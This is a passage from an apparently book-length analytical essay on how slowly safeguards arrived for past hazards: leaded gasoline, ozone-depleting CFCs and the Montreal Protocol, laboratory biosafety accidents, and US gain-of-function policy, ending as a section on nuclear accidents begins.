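Kehoe had promised that sales would stop as soon as somebody showed a hazard. In 2023 the EPA formally found that lead from aircraft engines contributes to air pollution that endangers public health. Federal law still prevents airports from restricting leaded aviation fuel until 2030 or until an acceptable replacement is available, whichever comes first. The delay has a safety reason, since the wrong fuel can damage an engine in flight. But lead is so hard to replace because engines were designed around it for a century.

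### The case record

Workers waited about four years after Clark's letter for Ethyl's safety measures, which were voluntary. The table covers the danger from car exhaust. The first bans addressing it came within days or weeks of Bayway, but none lasted. The United States took 53 years, from 1922 to 1975, to get its first binding safeguard that worked.

| Entry | Lead from car exhaust |
| --- | --- |
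| First credible warning | October 1922: Clark writes to the Public Health Service |
| Wide attention | October 1924 to early 1926, then little until about 1970 |
| First binding safeguard | 1924: temporary city and state bans. 1975: unleaded fuel for new cars with converters |
| Date it became adequate (no leaded fuel for road vehicles) | United States: 1996. Worldwide: July 2021 |
| Harm in the meantime | Probably most of the 824 million IQ points lost by Americans alive in 2015, plus a large but uncertain number of early deaths worldwide |
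| Whether it lasted | Yes for cars, though old lead remains in city soil |

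## The ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol

Thomas Midgley, who discovered that lead stopped engine knock, also headed the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants around 1930. The gases they replaced could poison people or catch fire. CFCs did neither, and manufacturers went on to use them in spray cans, plastic foam, air conditioners and electronics factories. CFCs passed all the usual industrial safety tests, which didn't cover effects on the upper atmosphere.

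### How CFCs destroy ozone

The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen turned out to be the problem:

1. CFCs don't break down in the lower atmosphere or wash out in rain, so over several years they drift up into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer is.
2. Strong ultraviolet light there splits them and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂). It then gives that atom up to a loose oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂) and is free to attack more ozone.

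Because chlorine is not used up when it destroys ozone, one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The process is faster over Antarctica. A ring of winter winds, the polar vortex, traps air so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere, and reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine into more destructive forms. Ozone levels then fall sharply when sunlight returns in spring.

Ozone loss was invisible and hard to measure. Ozone makes up less than one part per million of the atmosphere, and the amount overhead varies with the day, the season and the solar cycle. Benedick, the treaty's former chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that thirty years of readings had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes (*The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, 2005). The available ground-level measurements of ultraviolet light showed a decrease.

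Ozone loss over Antarctica came with even less warning. Chlorine there rose from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect on ozone, and then ozone levels began to collapse each spring. Some CFCs last more than a century, so by then the damage could not be reversed quickly, and waiting to measure it before acting would have meant decades of it.

### A scare about spray cans

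The first warning about chlorine and the ozone layer came from theory. In 1973, while studying rocket exhaust, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone in the stratosphere, though they knew of little chlorine there. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, reported in *Nature* that CFCs would carry large amounts of chlorine into the stratosphere.

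People couldn't see ozone depletion, but the spray cans blamed for it were in most American bathrooms. Newspapers could tell readers that their spray deodorant might give people skin cancer, and readers could switch to a roll-on. In a 2001 address to physicists, Benedick said that millions of such decisions between 1976 and 1978 caused the American market for CFC sprays to collapse before any government regulation.

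In 1977 Congress allowed the EPA to control any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and thereby endanger health. This was nearly the opposite of the Kehoe rule, under which leaded gasoline stayed on sale until somebody proved harm. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, four years after Molina and Rowland's paper. Aerosols had accounted for roughly half of American CFC use, and they were the easier half to give up.

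### A decade of resistance

After the ban, American interest faded, much as Downs's cycle predicts, while other uses of CFCs kept growing. DuPont, the largest producer, had promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. Kehoe had made almost the same promise about leaded gasoline fifty years earlier.

The science also seemed to be moving in the industry's favour. As chemists revised their models, the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to 2–4% in 1984. A reasonable official could have concluded then that the problem was shrinking, and DuPont had already cut back its search for substitutes.

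The strongest opposition came from the European Community, whose position, according to Benedick, relied heavily on data from a few companies. During the talks, his delegation came across an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. Most other governments were unaware or indifferent, and an Indian diplomat told him, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution."

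In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but contained no controls on CFCs. They also asked the UN Environment Programme to organise negotiations on controls, with a treaty to follow in 1987 if possible.

Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the figures seemed too extreme to believe. Satellites had recorded the loss too, but their software set aside readings that low as probable errors. The British government, which opposed strong controls, then stopped funding the work. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association paid for it instead, hoping for a definite answer either way.

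In September 1986 an American coalition of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs accepted international limits. Formal talks opened that December. On 16 September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol. It required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers.

### Did the hole force the treaty?

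The story is usually told as one in which people discovered the ozone hole and governments then acted to close it. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes a world "struck with fear" by the discovery. NOAA's *Discovering the Cause of the Ozone Hole*, a history by the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, describes governments acting after the discovery and the agency's research into its cause.

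The timing makes this plausible. Negotiators failed to agree on any controls in the seven years after the American aerosol ban, then agreed on some within 28 months of Farman's paper. American industry changed its position in the same period. Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole* says the cause was still in dispute but calls the losses "a vivid backdrop to the negotiations".

In Benedick's account, which differs from NOAA's, most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly during the talks because it did not fit the models of ozone loss and might have had a natural cause. The expedition that settled the matter was still taking measurements in the Antarctic stratosphere while delegates negotiated in Montreal, and it announced its first results about two weeks after they signed. Proof that CFCs were responsible came in March 1988, when an international panel reported its review of all the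 measurements. Benedick's dates are more convincing than NOAA's summary on this point. NOAA's Susan Solomon had proposed the right explanation in 1986, but it was still a hypothesis when the delegates signed.

Two other points support him. Governments had set the 1987 target before Farman's paper came out, so the timing is weaker evidence than it looks. And halving CFCs over more than a decade makes more sense as a response to models that predicted slow losses some decades away than as a response from people who thought CFCs were already destroying 40% of the ozone over a continent.

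But Benedick was defending his own life's work, which gave him a reason to credit foresight and diplomacy rather than a lucky scare. He also knew best what delegates argued in the negotiations, and their ministers at home may have had other worries. He himself calls the hole "alarming". Most likely, some treaty was coming anyway and the hole made a strong one easier to get, though how much easier is unclear.

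The hole clearly mattered once scientists had explained it. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. The panel reported on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making them. Pictures of the hole had been public for more than two years by then, so DuPont seems to have changed its position because scientists had attributed the hole to CFCs, not because of the pictures alone.

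### What was already in place

In Kingdon's terms, the problem reached governments when solutions and politics were unusually far along. The UN Environment Programme had held meetings on ozone since 1977. In 1984 American agencies and international bodies started a joint assessment, in which about 150 scientists from many countries produced three volumes on the state of the stratosphere. Delegates who disagreed about nearly everything else could argue from the same figures. Treaties followed Chernobyl much faster, within months, but they covered warning and assistance after an accident and did not require anyone to give up a product.

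Chemists knew of promising substitutes for CFCs, but no company was making them in quantity when the treaty was signed, and Benedick says the first targets were beyond the best technology then available. The treaty created a market for substitutes by making it certain that CFC sales would shrink. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. AT&T, working with a small Florida company, announced that it could clean circuit boards with a solvent made from citrus fruit.

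American companies had commercial as well as scientific reasons to support a treaty. They had already lost the aerosol market to a national ban, and a treaty would also bind their European competitors. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company was well placed to sell substitutes. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, notes that DuPont and the British firm ICI did much to shape governments' negotiating positions.

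The treaty's design dealt with several problems that defeated players in the threshold games. It took effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to act alone. Its trade restrictions made staying out expensive. Governments could also speed up the schedule for a controlled chemical by a two-thirds vote that bound every member, without ratifying a new treaty. Panels of experts regularly advised them on whether this was necessary.

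Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply. In 1990 governments added a fund to pay their costs, which helped persuade India and China to join the protocol. It was the first global environmental fund of its kind. According to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, governments agreed in November 2026 to give the fund a budget of $695 million for 2027–2029, nearly half of which was carried over from earlier years.

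Most surprisingly, the Reagan administration pressed for strong controls even though it disliked regulation. It nearly changed its position late in the talks, when officials who opposed the treaty pushed for a reversal and tried to have Benedick dismissed. They argued, among other things, that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. Congress, scientists and the press ridiculed this, and Reagan personally decided in favour of strong controls. If the opponents had made their case a little more carefully, the treaty could easily have been weaker or come later.

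### The treaty gets stronger

The 1987 limits were inadequate. CFCs leave the air so slowly that chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising even if emissions had been halved. In London in 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. Developing countries completed their phase-out by 2010. The list of controlled substances grew from 8 to more than 90.

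Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced some ozone-depleting chemicals, contain no chlorine and don't harm the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to cut them too. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

Governments have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* summarises the 2022 UN scientific assessment, which projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The full report of the 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

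The size of the hole in any one year is weak evidence of this trend. The 2025 hole was among the weakest in decades, but an unusually strong polar vortex made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring (NOAA, 2026). It covered 25 million square kilometres on average at the height of the season, and would have been about 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels.

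### The world avoided

Researchers estimate what the treaty prevented by simulating a world without it. Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues (2009) used a model in which the stratosphere's chemistry, temperature and winds affect one another. They assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would grow by 3% a year, reaching ten times its 1987 level by 2065, and compared the result with a simulation in which the treaty applied.

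In the simulation without regulation, global ozone was 17% below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67% below it by 2065. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years as cooling allowed the kind of ozone-destroying chemistry seen over Antarctica to begin there. By 2060, skin-burning ultraviolet light in the northern summer had more than doubled.

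These figures are best read as a warning in Schubert's sense. People would not have kept expanding CFC production for eighty years while the ozone layer stopped protecting them, and they had already given up CFC spray cans without a treaty. Without the 1987 treaty, there would probably have been a later one. But even a delay of ten or fifteen years would have done serious harm, because chlorine takes so long to leave the atmosphere.

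Shorter simulations depend less on that assumption. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) found that without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and a severe hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold winter of 2011.

Other researchers have estimated the treaty's effects on health and climate. The EPA (2020) estimated that the treaty and its amendments will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Paul Young and colleagues (2021) calculated that uncontrolled CFCs would have warmed the world by an extra 2.5°C by 2100. About 0.8°C of that would have come from plants absorbing less carbon dioxide because of ultraviolet damage. Both estimates have the same long-run problem as Newman's, and the health figures also depend on the assumption that people would spend as much time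 in the sun as before.

### The missing CFC-11

A ban on a gas is hard to police, because a small factory can make it out of sight. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that somebody was secretly making CFC-11, a banned gas once common in insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production of it since 2006, so its concentration in the air should have kept falling steadily, but after 2012 the decline slowed by about half. Montzka's team calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%.

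The gap between CFC-11 levels in the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which put the source of the new emissions in the north. Other pollutants reaching Hawaii in the same air suggested that the source was in eastern Asia. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined readings from stations in South Korea and Japan with models that traced the wind backwards. They attributed 40–60% of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly to two provinces. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

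This was impressive enforcement, but the first published report came about six years after the cheating began. The enforcement also depended on monitoring stations happening to be downwind. Nobody has firmly established where the rest of the increase came from, partly because large areas of the world have no suitable monitoring.

The gaps may be getting worse. In September 2026, WMO warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery was disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). Two months later, the treaty's members failed to agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They were also still trying to explain why the air contains more HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reports account for.

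Legal emissions are also a problem. The treaty does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials, or feedstocks, for other products, because people expected almost none to escape. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann et al., 2026) puts the leakage at about 3.6% of production, compared with 0.5% in the reference scenario. If leakage continues at that rate, it could delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. Governments postponed decisions on feedstocks in November 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025).

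### Subtle, vivid or cheap?

Ozone loss began as an inconspicuous danger, but experts noticed it and got governments to act before anyone could identify a victim. That counts against the second proposition, that inconspicuous dangers don't get adequate safeguards in time. It isn't a clear counterexample, however, because a scare over spray cans had made the danger conspicuous in the United States a decade before anyone observed an ozone hole. The United States, where the scare was strongest, later led the push for a treaty. Without the scare, governments might have taken much longer to listen to the scientists.

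The picture of the ozone hole probably influenced policy less than its fame suggests. It contributed mainly to the phase-outs after 1988, when scientists could say what had caused the hole.

The case for calling the problem cheap to solve is stronger. Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the EPA expected the treaty to cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing cancer deaths far into the future. The estimated benefit was still about $1.4 trillion if the United States alone cut its CFCs. These totals depend heavily on how one values deaths a century away, but acting alone would be worthwhile even if the benefits were 95% smaller, which made the choice easier than any faced by players in the threshold games.

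But few people in 1986 thought it was cheap. European governments faced the same chemistry and resisted, and companies said that substitutes were impossible or ruinously expensive. The costs were much lower than predicted, partly because the treaty gave those companies a reason to look for substitutes. Leaded gasoline also had alternatives, which Henderson mentioned in 1925, but nobody made its producers develop them.

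The other large difference from lead was who paid for the research. Governments, mainly through NASA and NOAA, funded most of the early work on ozone, whereas Kehoe's laboratory depended on money from the lead industry. If industry had controlled the ozone data, it could have pointed to thirty years of normal readings and said there was nothing to worry about.

*How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery* (2025), whose contributors include Marco González and Durwood Zaelke, describes the ozone layer as the only planetary system that people have endangered and then begun to restore. Since this is the only such success, it would be unwise to treat it as typical.

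### The case record

The worldwide lag was 15 years, from Molina and Rowland's paper in 1974 to the treaty's entry into force in 1989, compared with 53 years for lead from American car exhaust. The safeguards arrived in time by the looser definition, because they prevented most of the avoidable harm. They were late by the stricter one, because the ozone hole had already been opening every spring for about a decade.

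| Entry | Ozone-depleting chemicals |
| --- | --- |
| First credible warning | June 1974: Molina and Rowland's paper |
| Wide attention | United States: 1974–1978, over spray cans. Worldwide: from 1985, over the hole |
| First binding safeguard | 1978: US ban on most CFC aerosols. 1989: first worldwide limits |
| Date it became adequate (total ozone-depleting chemicals in the air falling) | Mid-1990s in the lower atmosphere, about 2000 over the Antarctic |
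| Harm in the meantime | An Antarctic hole every spring until about 2066, smaller losses elsewhere, and an uncertain number of extra skin cancers |
| Whether it lasted | Mostly. Monitoring caught the illegal CFC-11, but feedstock leaks continue and the network has gaps |

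## Accidents in biological laboratories

People who study germs sometimes catch them. Scientists have published reports of such infections since 1897, according to *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*. The public also knows about the danger. Films about escaped viruses are common, and the unresolved origin of COVID-19 has kept laboratories in the news since 2020. Governments have regulated this work for decades, but serious lapses still happen.

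Most countries sort laboratories into four *biosafety levels*. Level 1 is for microbes that don't make healthy people ill, and level 2 is for germs such as *Salmonella*. Level 3 is for serious diseases that spread through the air, such as tuberculosis, and requires controlled airflow and restricted entry. Level 4 is for germs like Ebola, and staff work in sealed suits or with sealed cabinets. A level describes a laboratory's building and working practices, not how often accidents happen there.

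Biosafety levels are often guidance rather than law. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that the United States has no general laboratory safety law with enforceable penalties. The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which since 2003 has registered and inspected laboratories that hold any of the especially dangerous germs and toxins on its list.

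### Faults that people already knew about

Janet Parker, a medical photographer, worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham. She fell ill with smallpox in August 1978 and died a month later, the last person known to have died of the disease. After a 1973 outbreak that began with a laboratory worker in London and killed two people, Britain had set up an expert group to vet such laboratories. The group had allowed the Birmingham laboratory to continue working. The World Health Organization had refused to make it an official smallpox centre, partly because of safety concerns, and the laboratory was due to close at the end of 1978.

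Nobody knows for certain how the virus reached Parker. Official investigators thought it had probably travelled through an air duct, but a court found this unproven and acquitted the university. Even so, Parker's death sped up the World Health Organization's existing effort to reduce the number of laboratories with smallpox. By 1984 only two laboratories, one American and one Soviet, officially kept the virus. This safeguard was unusually easy to adopt because vaccination had just wiped out the disease and few scientists still needed the virus.

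The 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Surrey also began with a known fault. The virus most likely escaped through old, leaking drains at Pirbright, a site shared by a government research institute and a vaccine company, Merial. The site was licensed and inspected, but managers had known for years that the drains needed work, and the institute and Merial had not agreed who would pay. The ministry that licensed the site also funded much of its research. The virus reached eight farms, and the outbreak cost the country well over £100 million. The government then handed inspections to the independent Health and Safety Executive and paid for new laboratories.

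### Germs that were supposed to be dead

The SARS epidemic ended in July 2003, and within two months the virus infected someone in a laboratory. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* counts six escapes: one from a level 3 laboratory in Singapore, one from a level 4 laboratory in Taipei and four from a single level 3 laboratory in Beijing.

The Singapore student who caught SARS was studying a different virus, West Nile, and did not know that his samples also contained SARS. Investigators found poor records, defective equipment and too little training. None of his 84 known contacts fell ill. Singapore passed a law on dangerous germs in 2005.

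Researchers in Beijing had used SARS virus in an ordinary room because they believed a treatment had killed it. One of them infected a nurse and her own mother, who died. The outbreak reached nine people in April 2004. The head of China's disease control agency resigned, and the government issued national regulations for laboratories that handle pathogens that November.

American laboratories made the same kind of mistake. Also in 2004, researchers at a children's hospital in Oakland, California, received live anthrax from a supplier that thought it was dead. Nobody fell ill, and the rules did not change. Ten years later, scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent supposedly dead anthrax to colleagues in less secure laboratories, potentially exposing more than 75 people. Within weeks, the CDC disclosed that it had also shipped flu samples contaminated with a deadly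 bird flu, and government staff found forgotten smallpox vials from the 1950s in a storeroom in Maryland. In 2015 the US Army discovered that its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had sent live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories over more than a decade.

The select agent rules covered live anthrax in detail but did not specify how laboratories should prove that a batch was dead. The CDC temporarily stopped shipments and appointed a laboratory safety chief. Revised rules corrected the omission in 2017, 13 years after the Oakland incident. Madsen and colleagues found a similar pattern at airlines, which learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious.

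### Releases into the air

In April 1979 anthrax spores drifted from a Soviet military plant over the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. A defector later said that workers had removed a clogged filter and nobody had replaced it. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already banned the whole programme, but the treaty had no inspectors. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and American scientists then mapped the victims and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then the programme had continued for more than a decade after the accident. The lack of inspections is still the treaty's main weakness, because talks on adding them collapsed in 2001.

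The Lanzhou release of 2019 infected far more people but was less deadly. A vaccine factory in the Chinese city used expired disinfectant to treat its waste gas for about four weeks that summer. Live *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock and can give people months of fever and joint pain, blew towards a veterinary institute nearby. Officials knew of fewer than 200 infections at the end of the year, but the total passed 10,000 after wider testing. The authorities shut the workshop, cancelled the factory's licences for the vaccines and punished eight people. China passed a biosecurity law in 2020, but COVID-19 was a much bigger reason for it than the Lanzhou release.

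Nearly all of these places were already subject to rules or official supervision. The usual failure was at step 5, enforcement and upkeep, where public attention helps least because the public doesn't follow details such as the expiry date of a factory's disinfectant.

### Counting accidents

Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched journals and news reports from around the world. They found 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes from laboratories. One common type of *Salmonella* caused half of the infections. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* reports that errors in following procedures accounted for 69.3% of the events in this review.

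The figure of 309 is not a reliable count of the infections that happened. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, a newer review by some of the same researchers (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues), covers 2000 to 2024 and found 712. Three extra years can hardly account for 403 more infections, so most of the difference probably comes from how the researchers searched and what they counted.

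Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* points out that few countries require anyone to report a laboratory accident, so lists of accidents depend on what laboratories choose to publish. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a separate catalogue, found every earlier list incomplete.

The best official figures come from the United States, where laboratories must report every "release" of a select agent. A release can be anything from a needle injury to a spill outside a safety cabinet. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives the figures for 2004–2010, and those for 2019 are in a report to Congress that the campaign group Judicial Watch obtained.

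| Period | Releases reported per year | Resulting infections per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2004–2010 | 91 on average | 1.6 on average |
| 2019 | 219 | 0 |
| 2024 | 273 | 0 |

These figures do not establish that accidents have tripled or that they have become harmless. Of the 273 releases reported in 2024, 190 came from places that were not registered to hold select agents, such as hospital laboratories that discovered a dangerous germ in a patient's sample after somebody had already handled it. Registered laboratories reported the other 83. If hospitals have become better at recognising these germs or reporting releases, the total would rise even with no change in safety.

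More honest reporting can also make a laboratory look worse. Suppose it has 20 accidents one year and reports half of them. The next year it has 15 and reports them all. Accidents fall by a quarter, but reports rise from 10 to 15.

Even a perfect count of accidents wouldn't give an accident rate without the number of hours worked, which nobody collects. The number of people approved to handle select agents is a rough substitute. It fell from 10,639 in 2010 to 8,902 in 2024, when registered laboratories reported about nine releases per 1,000 approved people. But some approved people handle anthrax every day and others almost never do. Worldwide, there isn't even a rough substitute, because nobody knows how many level 3 laboratories exist. The United States alone had 1,362 in 2008.

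Accident reporting may improve. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research, now requires accident reports only for work with engineered genetic material. A draft policy from NIH (2026) would cover natural germs as well. Funded institutions would have to report every incident at biosafety levels 3 and 4, according to a comparison of the two sets of rules by NIH (2026). That would give a better count of accidents, but still no record of the hours worked.

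### Does biosafety work?

Many experts think the risk of an escape is low where regulation is strict, and some good evidence supports them. None of the 273 releases in 2024 made anybody ill, although 945 people received health checks or treatment as a precaution. Thousands of people handle germs such as plague, anthrax and Ebola, yet the Federal Select Agent Program says that no laboratory worker has died from regulated work with them since the program began in 2003.

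The programme's record covers less than it seems to, though. In 2009 a University of Chicago scientist died after catching plague from a weakened strain, which the programme exempted because it was supposed to be harmless. In 2012 a researcher in San Francisco died of a meningitis bacterium that was not on the programme's list. In 2014 monkeys in an outdoor colony at Tulane University's primate centre in Louisiana caught a select agent that scientists were studying in a laboratory on the same site. The programme still reports no animal disease outbreaks from regulated work, presumably because it doesn't count a few infected monkeys as an outbreak.

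People also tend to notice an escape only when the germ appears where it is not normally found. Smallpox in Birmingham in 1978 and foot-and-mouth disease in Surrey could hardly have come from anywhere except a laboratory. If a common flu strain escaped, doctors would see only a few more people with flu. *Genomic population structure associated with repeated escape of Salmonella enterica ATCC14028s* describes escapes that had gone unnoticed. Bacteria closely related to a standard laboratory strain of *Salmonella* had turned up in rivers in the United States and Mexico, and on fruit, vegetables and nuts. Genetic comparison showed that the strain had escaped more than once. The number of known escapes is therefore a minimum, and the true number is unknown.

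A bigger problem is that the worst escapes may be too rare to show up in a short record. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one escape in 1,000 starts a pandemic that kills a million people and the other 999 kill nobody. Escapes would then kill an average of 1,000 people each. But a record of 100 escapes would have about a 90% chance of containing no deaths, and anyone who relied on it could easily conclude that the danger was small.

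An accident with a stored virus may already have caused one global outbreak. In 1977 a flu virus almost identical to strains from around 1950 reappeared and spread around the world. The *Salmonella* paper lists it as a laboratory escape. Another leading explanation is a vaccine trial that went wrong, which would also have been an accident with a stored virus.

The evidence indicates that work in well-regulated laboratories rarely kills staff, but it doesn't show that the chance of a catastrophic escape is acceptably low.

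### American policy since 2014

The US lapses of 2014 caused an uproar, and the White House responded quickly. In October of that year it paused new funding for some *gain-of-function* research, which gives a germ new or stronger abilities. The pause covered experiments that might make flu, SARS or a related disease, MERS, more harmful or contagious. It would not have prevented any of the accidents that prompted it, which involved mislabelled anthrax, contaminated samples and forgotten vials. Scientists had been arguing about gain-of-function work since 2011, when two teams made bird flu spread between ferrets, and critics already had a proposal when the accidents drew attention. This fits Kingdon's account of policymaking, in which people often have a proposal ready before a problem gives them the chance to promote it.

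Attention then faded. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and added an extra review for risky proposals (The Verge, *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding*, 2017). Reviewers considered only a handful of projects in the following years. COVID-19 renewed attention to the subject, and in May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy, due to take effect a year later.

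On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and required a replacement policy within 120 days. The deadline passed with no policy, and Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It replaces the 2024 policy and the 2012, 2014 and 2017 policies on which the 2024 policy built.

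A 2026 U.S. government policy bans federal funding for research that could produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ more transmissible or bringing back an extinct one, if the results could seriously harm society. An independent board reviews borderline proposals. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

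The measure is stronger than the earlier reviews, but private laboratories that take no federal money can ignore it unless Congress passes a law, and its definitions are vague. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, fears that it could be either too lax or too strict, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half of the 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should pay for safer facilities and better training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

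The policy's details were still unsettled in late 2026. One section gave agencies until 17 November to issue instructions, and another gave them until 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until its own requirements were ready. Researchers were again waiting to learn which experiments the government would fund, twelve years after the first pause.

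### Acting before an accident

Scientists have twice warned about a biological technology before it hurt anybody. In the early 1970s they learned to move genes from one organism to another, and some worried that an altered bacterium might spread a new disease. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to hold off on the riskiest experiments, and researchers around the world largely did. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work could resume with precautions matched to each experiment's risk. In 1976 NIH made such precautions a condition of its grants.

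The feared epidemics never came. NIH began relaxing the rules within a few years, as evidence built up that most of this work was safe. Asilomar may therefore have been a well-managed response to a false alarm. Either way, the delay was short and did little harm. Scientists could agree quickly because only a few laboratories had the technique, most of them depended on public money, and no industry had grown up around it yet. By Collingridge's reasoning, a technology is easiest to control at this stage.

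A safeguard can stay focused for decades on the worry that prompted it. Half a century after they were written, the NIH guidelines still require accident reports for engineered genetic material but not for natural germs.

The newer warning concerns *mirror life*. Many molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. Scientists might eventually build bacteria from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, several of whom had worked towards creating mirror cells, warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria and that few natural predators could eat them, so they might spread widely and kill people, animals and plants. The group thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and asked that nobody create them without strong evidence of safety.

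Nineteen months later, a six-word footnote in the July 2026 policy put the creation of mirror organisms under the policy's funding ban. Some scientists consider a ban premature, and no country has yet outlawed the work. The American policy doesn't cover private or foreign laboratories that take no federal money. Still, this was a very fast response, given that no mirror organism exists.

Both warnings count against the second proposition, that inconspicuous dangers go unhandled. Hardly anyone outside biology was worried about mirror bacteria in 2024. The scientists who understood the danger were also the ones who would have had to stop work, and they gave up much less by stopping than Pirbright would have spent on new drains.

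### The case record

For escapes, the standard in this table is that no laboratory accident infects people outside the workplace.

| Entry | Escapes from laboratories | Mirror life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First credible warning | 1897: published reports of infected laboratory workers | December 2024: 38 scientists write in *Science* |
| Wide attention | In bursts, including 1978, 2014 and from 2020 | Mostly among scientists |
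| First binding safeguard | United States: 1976 for engineered organisms, 2003 for listed germs and toxins | July 2026: US ban on federal funding |
| Date it became adequate | Not yet, as Lanzhou showed in 2019 | Not yet, because private and most foreign work is exempt |
| Harm in the meantime | At least 66 deaths at Sverdlovsk, over 10,000 infections at Lanzhou, several deaths elsewhere and possibly the 1977 flu pandemic | None |
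| Whether it lasted | Smallpox stocks have stayed at two official sites. US policy on risky experiments has changed repeatedly | Too early to tell |

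## Nuclear weapons accidents and false alarms

The danger of nuclear weapons was obvious after Hiroshima, and films, school drills and protest marches kept it in view for decades. If a conspicuous danger were enough to ensure good safeguards, nuclear weapons should have had excellent ones early on.

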